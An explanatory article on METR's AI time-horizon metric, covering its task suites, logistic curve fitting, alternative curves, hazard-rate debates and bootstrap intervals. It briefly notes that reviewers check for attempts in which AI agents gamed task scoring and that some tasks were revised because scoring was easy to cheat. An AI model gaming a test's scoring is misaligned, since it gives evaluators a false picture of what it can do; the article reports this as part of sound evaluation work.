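# Uncertainty in AI time-horizon estimates and their doubling times

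## What a time horizon measures and how the trend is drawn

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of the computer tasks it can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. An AI will usually finish short tasks and fail at most long ones. Its 50% time horizon, or time horizon for short, is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is one half. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and published its first horizons in March 2025. The horizons of successive AI models have risen steeply and fairly regularly since 2019, and forecasters extend this trend to estimate when AI could take over AI research itself.

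METR rates tasks by how long they take humans because an ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, can track AI progress only for a limited time. The tasks in a benchmark tend to be similar in difficulty, so new models fail nearly all of them at first and pass nearly all of them a few years later. After that, the benchmark is saturated, meaning its score can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in the podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) that people who wanted to follow progress over many years had to compare one benchmark with the next by intuition. Measuring tasks in human time puts those that take a few seconds and those that take many hours on the same scale.

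A time horizon also measures something other than cleverness. Rein pointed out that AI models could solve mathematical olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet failed at slightly complicated errands. Rein's rough intuition is that human time tracks the number of actions a task requires. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, though the equation surely requires more expertise. Rein replied that the measure leaves out expertise deliberately, since increasingly hard exam questions already test it, and conceded that what the measure does capture is still an open question.

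### From timed people to a trend line

METR starts by hiring contractors, professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They try to finish each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person making it is a baseliner. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of its successful baselines. For two baselines, this is the square root of their product, for three it is the cube root, and so on. Baselines of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half, so one very slow person raises the result less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the measure, used more than 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. For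 21 tasks with no baseline, it relied on researchers' estimates.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its sequence of actions, and has it attempt each task several times. The model gets about eight attempts per task in the 2025 paper and six under the procedure described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On its eight-hour machine-learning tasks, for instance, the AI must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the AI gamed the scoring. One evaluation involves roughly a thousand attempts and takes at least a week or two.

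METR fits a success curve to these results. This S-shaped (logistic) curve gives the AI's chance of success at each human time, and it falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the human time at which it crosses 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

To find the trend, METR repeats this measurement for many models and plots each model's horizon against the date its developer announced the model. It then draws a straight line through the frontier models, which are those that had the longest horizon measured so far when they came out. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, or how long the frontier horizon takes to double, which was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

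### What is in the task suites

The first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) contributed 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. METR wrote them because it could not otherwise place early models like GPT-2 on the scale. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, which METR rates at eight hours each.

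Three examples show the range of tasks. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from sample files. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold gain while preserving all the program's functions. Kwa and colleagues judged that tasks begin to resemble a project somebody might pay for at around one hour.

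Most tasks belong to a family of similar tasks. An AI that solves one task in a family will often solve the others, so a large family provides less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks then counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, the suite described in its *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53 others, some of them because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Even so, METR has warned on its chart since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

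METR responded with a harder set of tasks, TH2, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced in November. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. The update also included work that a program can't mark. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

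### Logarithms, doublings and intervals

The vertical axis of METR's chart is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal differences. The step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from four hours to eight. Anything that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line on this kind of chart, so drawing a straight line through the points amounts to claiming that growth is exponential.

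Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, at two seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings, in a little more than six years, which works out to one doubling about every six months. The trend line through all the frontier models, which o3 sits above, gives a longer doubling time of seven months.

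Equal steps on the chart are not necessarily equally difficult for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. A steady line in human time can therefore include stretches where progress was easier.

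METR publishes each horizon with a 95% interval. It redraws the tasks and attempts at random thousands of times, recomputes the horizon each time and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. A narrow interval means that another draw of similar tasks would have given much the same estimate. The interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, quotes an estimate of about 12 hours with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, declined to take the 12 hours literally because the suite had few very long tasks and the model had solved most of them.

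### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often think it means that an AI can work unattended for that long. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon mostly reflects a mix of tasks the AI reliably solves and tasks it reliably fails, rather than even odds on each task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, near its estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of them on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some attempts. A user who retries a failed task will therefore often see it fail again. The mix of tasks also affects the estimate.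 GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours and 34 minutes on the TH1.1 suite, so a quoted horizon means little unless one knows which suite it came from.

A long task, in METR's sense, is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the previous repairs can understand. A long job made of many small, separate ones does not qualify. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

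The most serious mistake is to assume the horizon applies to every job. METR's baseliners start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and an employee who knows the project may need far less. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear goals and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards.

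Some outside figures suggest how large the gap may be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, inferred 80% horizons from a broader index of AI benchmarks, converted them to METR's scale, and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had released for their own models on in-house work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself expects differences of roughly this size between kinds of work, so Naam's conclusion that the charts badly mislead is too strong as a criticism of the measurement. It is a better criticism of assuming that a horizon measured on tidy tasks also applies to the daily work of a research laboratory.

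### How the chart became a forecasting tool

Kwa and colleagues credit the researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of rating AI by how long its tasks take humans. Their March 2025 paper turned the idea into a measurement, using the TH1 suite and 12 frontier models going back to 2019. METR kept adding models through the year and moved to TH1.1 in January 2026, re-estimating 14 of them with new tasks and new testing software. Most of the new horizons fell inside the old intervals, but horizons tended to drop for older models and rise for newer ones, which steepened the recent part of the trend. The November 2026 update introduced the TH2 tasks and put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

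By then the chart had become influential outside METR. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). METR had a related purpose from the start. Rein told AXRP that METR tests software and machine-learning work partly because some of the dangers that most concern it depend on AI becoming good at AI research. If AI systems could do that research, progress might speed up a great deal, and governments and companies would want to know in advance when that would happen.

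A forecaster gets a date by choosing a required horizon, the length of task at which AI could supposedly do the job, and finding where the trend line reaches it. Kwa and colleagues did this for tasks of one working month, 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That horizon is six and a half doublings from o3's 110 minutes, so each month of error in the doubling time shifts the date by six and a half months. It is fewer than three doublings from the 27 hours measured in November 2026, so errors in the doubling time matter less and errors in the measured horizon matter more. If the true horizon is half the published one, the date is one doubling time later.

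## Fitting a success curve to one model's results

METR fits a separate success curve to each model, and two numbers determine the whole curve. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Rearranging gives p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), so the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^β. With a slope of 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds. With a slope of 0.6, it cuts them by only a third.

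A program searches for the h and β that make the model's results most probable. For each task, it computes a score, S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p), where S is the share of attempts that succeeded. The score is at most zero, and it is lower the worse the curve predicted the result. The program weights the scores so that large task families don't dominate, and keeps the curve with the highest total. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry refitted the curves without the weighting, and the horizons changed by less than 10%.

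The 80% horizon comes from the same two numbers. Succeeding four times in five means odds of four to one, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.6 it is a tenth. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

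### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon when Barry wrote, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour and 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The formula then predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

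Predicted success drops by only 13 percentage points between 12-hour and 30-hour tasks, and the TH1.1 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR therefore observes the upper part of the S-shaped curve and infers the rest from the assumed shape.

Long tasks do little to correct a wrong estimate of the horizon. If the horizon were 9 hours instead of 12 and the slope were the same, predicted success on a 16-hour task would be 42% instead of 46%. Even if TH1.1's 31 tasks of eight hours or more were all unrelated, luck would typically shift the success rate on them by about 9 points, which is too much to distinguish the two horizons. Repeating attempts at the same tasks helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Fithian found that all attempts had the same outcome for 83% of model-task pairs, whereas METR's curves would imply about 60% if attempts were independent.

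### Why failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Because long tasks constrain the curve so weakly, a few surprising failures on short tasks can move the 50% crossing a long way. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or 0.7, on a task that the curve gave a 50% chance of success, but by ln 1000, or 6.9, on a task that it gave a 99.9% chance. A flatter curve reduces these large penalties by predicting more failures on easy tasks, so it can have a higher log-likelihood overall even if it fits the rest of the data worse.

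If two curves both predict 66% success on four-hour tasks, the flatter one has a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon. A curve with a slope of 1 crosses 50% at 7.7 hours and 80% at 1 hour and 56 minutes. One with a slope of 0.6 crosses 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 1 hour and 11 minutes.

Barry tested how much this matters by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, leaving the other results unchanged. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The altered results are at least as good as the real ones on every task, so METR's method would have given a strictly better model a shorter 50% horizon. The same change did not substantially cut the 50% horizon of any other model, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the end of the suite.

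The failures responsible are probably on tasks that take between 1 and 15 minutes. Leaving out the SWAA tasks, which all take less than a minute, changes the horizons by less than 10%. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 an abrupt drop in success between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks, which a smooth curve can't follow.

Long tasks can distort the estimate too, but in the other direction. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the model solved about 60% (±15 points) of tasks between one and two hours long. It solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long, and these failures lowered the whole curve, so it also fell below the observed success rate on shorter tasks. Each range had so few tasks that neither rate is very reliable, so it is hard to say whether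 the curve or the raw success rate was closer to the truth.

### The regularization mistake

Until March 2026, METR's code made the curves even flatter through regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted numbers small and can steady a fit when data are scarce. The code maximised ten times the weighted total described above, minus β². The β² term pulled the slopes towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that a task's length makes no difference to success, so there was no good reason to pull the slopes that way.

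METR corrected the mistake on March 3, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The mistake had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak ones, and had less effect on those in between. It had also shortened 80% horizons for all models. Since the strong models are the recent ones, the mistake made progress look slightly faster than it was.

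A 20% correction is about a third of a doubling, which is small on METR's chart but larger than many of the gaps between rival models that people discuss when a new point appears. In a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors had warned that many readers overstate how precise the horizons are.

### Other curves give other horizons

If failures on easy tasks distort a logistic fit, a different curve might avoid the problem. Barry tried eleven alternatives but did not tune any of them at length.

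Some methods keep the logistic shape and change one assumption. The fixed-slope method fits a single β for all models. Barry first tried regularization that pulled each slope toward the average instead of toward zero. This improved predictions, and stronger pulls improved them further, so Barry gave every model the same slope. Another method, the reliability ceiling, multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. Barry based this number loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 tries. A variant also lets each task's chance of success differ somewhat from the curve, with all attempts at the task sharing that chance.

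Other methods replace the logistic curve with one of a different shape. The Cauchy curve, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π with x = β(ln h − ln t), approaches 100% much more slowly. On an easy task where a logistic curve predicts a 2% chance of failure, a Cauchy curve with the same h and β predicts 8%. Another alternative, the Weibull curve, comes from the study of how long things last before they fail, and it has prompted its own debate.

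Another option is to keep the curve's shape but score the fit by least squares, which penalises the squared gap between predicted and observed success. This penalty can never exceed 1. A failure on a task with a 99.9% predicted chance of success then counts about four times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance, instead of ten times. Barry applied least squares to both the logistic and the Cauchy curve.

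The remaining methods don't assume a formula for the curve. One fits a spline, a flexible curve that can bend but can't rise as tasks get longer. Another fits a sequence of pieces that also falls with task length. A rolling average computes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. A local regression fits a short line around each length, using the nearest half of the data.

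For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Other models generally vary less. Barry printed several of the estimates only after a correction for errors in the human times, along with the percentage by which it changed them. Undoing the correction gives approximate horizons for Opus 4.6 under four of the curves:

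| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's) | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic, reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Logistic, fixed slope | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

These estimates all lie well inside the published 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the differences are systematic. Most of the alternatives shorten the 50% horizon of recent models, by up to 35%, and many lengthen the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore near the top of the range. An estimate that is 1.5 times too long is off by about 0.6 of a doubling. A forecast that starts from this one measurement would then be off by two months at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, or four months at the older doubling time of seven months.

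### Which curve predicts best

Barry compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting a model's curve to the remaining tasks, and checking how well each method predicted the model's success on the omitted ones. Leaving out whole families keeps near-copies of the omitted tasks out of the fit.

The fixed-slope curve did best, both by squared error and by the logarithmic score that METR uses for fitting, so giving each model its own slope evidently adds more noise than information. The local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic curves came next and were hard to rank against each other.

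Fithian confirmed this with a different test, which divided the 79 families into five groups and scored the predictions in twelve ways. The fixed slope beat separate slopes on every score except one that depends only on the 50% horizon and counts every task equally. This exception matters somewhat because the 50% horizon is the number people quote, but the fixed slope won on the same score when related tasks counted for less. Separate splines for each model did poorly, though one spline shared by all models predicts better than any straight line in log time.

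The fixed-slope figure of about 8.4 hours therefore seems a better single estimate for Opus 4.6 than the separate-slope figure of 12 hours, though the evidence is not conclusive. The tests average over some twenty models, most of which have horizons well within the suite's range of task lengths, and they can't check any prediction beyond 30 hours. If the newest models have flatter curves than their predecessors, a fit with a common slope would miss the difference. Still, Barry's correction for errors in the human times brings the estimates from all four curves in the table to within about an hour of each other, at roughly 7 to 8 hours, which suggests that the 12-hour figure is the outlier.

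### Why 80% horizons are fragile

Many users care more about the 80% horizon, since a tool that fails half the time is often useless. METR reads this horizon off the fitted curve rather than measuring it separately. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit success rates on easy and hard tasks independently.

This can make a model look less reliable than its predecessor even if it does at least as well on tasks of every length. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 15 minutes. Its successor does equally well on short tasks and much better on long ones. If the successor's fitted curve has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is 1 hour and 11 minutes, so it would look slightly less reliable on METR's chart.

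Something like this may have happened with real models. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a very long 50% horizon for its time but an unremarkable 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for earlier models. Either these models are unusually erratic on easy tasks, or a few failures distorted their fitted curves. The second explanation looks more likely for Opus 4.6, because changing its results on tasks under 15 minutes almost doubled its 80% horizon.

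The trend in 80% horizons appears steadier than the individual figures. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. The slope of a model's fitted curve determines the ratio between its two horizons, so the two trends must match if slopes don't drift over time. The similar doubling times show that slopes had not drifted much by early 2025, but they are little evidence that the 80% horizons themselves are accurate.

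These suites cannot support horizon estimates at higher levels of reliability. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure a 95% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR still expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

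The logistic formula describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation. It assumes that a long task is a chain of steps and that failing any step fails the whole task. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute a human would need, the success rate declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

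Under this account, a model's 50% horizon determines its horizons at all other success rates. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord drew exponential curves over six of METR's published charts and judged that they fit roughly as well as the logistic curves, better for some models and worse for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

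People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant risk of failure would predict. It was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, when a constant risk would have brought it far below that. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but he also pointed out that the data combined people of different ability, which could produce the same effect.

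A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, soon cast doubt on the half-life model. It gives the chance of success as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k describes how the risk changes. If k is 1, the risk is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the work goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of constant risk. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human value, which would have explained its mismatched horizons. Its k was not lower, and Ord attributed the mismatch to noise in the results of any single model.

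Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, so the comparison did not settle which curve to use. The fits are similar because the curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data are. They differ at the ends, and Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic figure.

Estimates of a model's 99% horizon can vary widely with the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, the horizon would be about 10 minutes if the risk of failure were constant and the 50% horizon were 12 hours. The fixed-slope curve gives about 2 minutes, METR's logistic curve about 20 seconds, and the Weibull curve less than 10 seconds. Because they differ so much, these estimates are almost useless to anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100.

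### Why the curve can't show how risk changes during a task

A deeper problem with inferring falling risk from a success curve is that METR's data are cross-sectional. Each task appears at only one length, so the eight-hour tasks are different tasks from the four-hour ones, not longer versions of them. The curve's shape therefore depends on both how risk changes during a task and how much tasks differ in difficulty.

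If half the tasks at every length had a half-life of one hour and the other half had a half-life of 16 hours, overall success would be 73% at one hour, 58% at two, 45% at four and 36% at eight. If every task carried the same constant risk, success would fall from 73% at one hour to 53% at two, 28% at four and 8% at eight. The decline is slower in the mixed case because successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier half. This makes the agent look as if it becomes less likely to fail as it works, even though the risk is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

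Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less can arise from tasks that each have a constant risk of failure, provided the tasks differ in difficulty in the right way. Such a curve therefore can't rule out constant risk within each task. The slope is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is true of 19 of the 20 models that Zhao analysed on TH1.1.

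Zhao also considered tasks in which risk follows a Weibull pattern with some k, multiplied by a difficulty that varies from task to task. A logistic curve with slope β is then compatible with every k from β upward. Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6 could come from tasks in which risk falls (k = 0.6), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). All three produce the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant risk on tasks of varied difficulty, a Weibull fit returned a k of 0.53, close to the values that had persuaded Ord that risk falls.

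Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. The more tasks of a given length differ in difficulty, the more two attempts at the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. In Zhao's setup, the chance that two attempts both succeed at length t equals the chance that one succeeds at length 2^(1/k) · t. With a constant risk, for instance, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. Comparing the two success rates therefore gives an estimate of k.

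Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no sign of falling risk. For nine of the ten models on TH1.1 with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the 95% interval indicated rising risk. The evidence for rising risk is shaky, because none of the ten intervals excluded a constant risk when Zhao kept only the tasks that baseliners had timed.

It also assumes that the opening of a long task is no harder than the same steps would be as a short task, which can't be tested with METR's data. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic steps with known answers. Each step multiplied the previous value by one number from a list and added another. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to 48 steps. For gpt-oss-20b,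 an open-weight model from OpenAI tested at 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 32 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect.

The experiment used small models on an artificial task, and METR's agents may behave differently. But it shows that a longer task can be harder from its early steps, and evaluators who record success only at the end can't distinguish this from risk that builds up along the way. Zhao suggests recording whether an attempt is still correct at fixed checkpoints, on tasks that share an opening. The distinction doesn't affect the 50% horizon, which only marks where success crosses one half, but it does affect claims about the cause, including the idea that people do better than AI agents on long tasks because they are better at correcting their errors.

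## The bootstrap interval and what it leaves out

A fitted curve gives one horizon from one set of tasks. The same AI would have had a somewhat different horizon on other tasks of the same general kind, and the 95% interval is METR's estimate of how different. METR can't write hundreds of new suites, so it uses a bootstrap, which treats the existing suite as a stand-in for all the tasks METR might have written and draws simulated suites from it at random.

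### Redrawing the suite

METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, in five steps:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the real suite. Each draw is from the full list, so some families come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Within each of these families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each of these tasks, draw from the model's attempts in the same way.
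4. Recompute the weights that keep large families from dominating.
5. Fit a success curve to the result and record the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the process 10,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons, so it excludes the 250 shortest and the 250 longest.

Redrawing changes the suite a lot. Any one of TH1.1's 79 families is missing from about 37% of redraws and appears at least twice in about 26%. A small invented suite shows how this can affect a horizon.

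Suppose the suite has five families of equal size, and each copy of a family in a redraw counts separately. An AI succeeds in 90% of its attempts at a family of 15-minute tasks, 80% at one-hour tasks and 70% at four-hour tasks. The other two families both consist of 16-hour tasks. The AI succeeds in 60% of its attempts at speeding up programs but in only 20% of its attempts at finding security flaws. Fitting a logistic curve to three possible draws gives these results:

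| Families in the draw | Slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All five once | 0.64 | 9.6 hours |
| Speed-up family twice, security family absent | 0.40 | 41 hours |
| Security family twice, speed-up family absent | 0.93 | 4.9 hours |

The AI's success rate in each task family is the same in all three rows, but swapping one family of long tasks for another changes its time horizon by a factor of eight.

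### Why more attempts barely narrow the interval

Running an AI more often on the same tasks is cheap but adds limited information, because attempts at the same task mostly end the same way. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If an AI has a 98% chance of success on a task, six independent attempts will all have the same outcome 89% of the time. With an 80% chance of success, they will agree 26% of the time, and with a 50% chance, only 3%. Across METR's data, chance alone would make about 60% of sets of attempts unanimous, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

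GPT-5's results near its own horizon, which split about evenly into tasks it always, never and sometimes solved, give an idea of how much information the extra attempts add. If it solves the mixed third half the time, the variance between tasks is 1/6 and the total variance is 1/4, so the correlation ρ between two attempts at the same task is two thirds. A standard formula converts n correlated attempts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

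n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six attempts at a task are then worth 1.38 independent attempts, eight are worth 1.41, and no number of attempts is worth more than 1.5. METR therefore lost almost no precision by going from about eight attempts per task to six. Compared with six attempts, unlimited attempts would reduce the error in the success rate on these tasks by only 4%.

Results on tasks in the same family are also correlated, though less strongly. The amount of independent evidence in a TH1.1 evaluation is therefore closer to the number of families (79) than to the number of tasks (228) or attempts (roughly 1,400). If results within each family were perfectly correlated, an interval that treated all the attempts as independent would be about four times too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian also used the family as the unit when calculating how reliably one fitting method beat another.

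Even 79 overstates the evidence about a strong model. If the slope is held fixed, the information a task provides about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted chance of success. A task with a predicted 98% success rate provides about a thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% rate. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, most of the information about the horizon comes from the few families with tasks of several hours or more.

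### Why the intervals stretch upward

When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, METR put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The lower end is shorter than the estimate by a factor of 2.7, and the upper end is longer by a factor of 4.2. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures Cotra quotes are even more lopsided. Earlier models had fairly even intervals, as the TH1.1 figures from METR show:

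| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
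| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

All but the last row date from before METR corrected its regularization mistake, but the upper end of the interval clearly moves further above the point estimate as a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks.

This is partly because a flat curve crosses the 50% line at a shallow angle, so a small change in slope moves the crossing a long way. In the invented suite, lowering the slope by 0.24 in one redraw multiplies the horizon by 4.2, while raising it by 0.29 in the other only halves the horizon.

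The suite also provides far more evidence against a short horizon than against a long one. If a model does well on many tasks that take a person two to five hours, its horizon is unlikely to be one hour. Ruling out a horizon of 60 hours would require failures on tasks of about that length, and TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1 and roughly doubled the number of long tasks, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

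In some redraws, the AI succeeds more than half the time even on the longest tasks. The logistic formula still produces a horizon, because a curve with a positive slope must reach 50% somewhere, and the bootstrap counts this extrapolated figure like any other. In the invented suite, about one redraw in thirteen contains neither family of 16-hour tasks. If such a redraw has the 15-minute family once and the two remaining families twice each, its horizon is 24 hours, six times the length of its longest task.

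The same thing must happen with Opus 4.6, since the upper end of its interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. That end therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A method that assumes no formula for the curve can't extrapolate this way. Barry simulated extra error in the human times and fitted a local regression to Opus 4.6's results. Some curves never crossed 50%, and Barry gave no 50% horizon for that method.

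An upper end of this kind reflects the limits of the evidence and is a poor guide to how capable the model might plausibly be. When METR published the Opus 4.5 estimate, it said it would be surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours, given its experience with the model and the model's results on other benchmarks. The bootstrap doesn't include that knowledge because it uses only the results on the suite.

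### What the interval includes and omits

The interval accounts for chance in which tasks ended up in the suite and in how the AI's attempts at them turned out. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The interval may be slightly too wide for these two sources of chance, because the observed differences between task families already include some of both, and resampling families, tasks and attempts counts part of it again.

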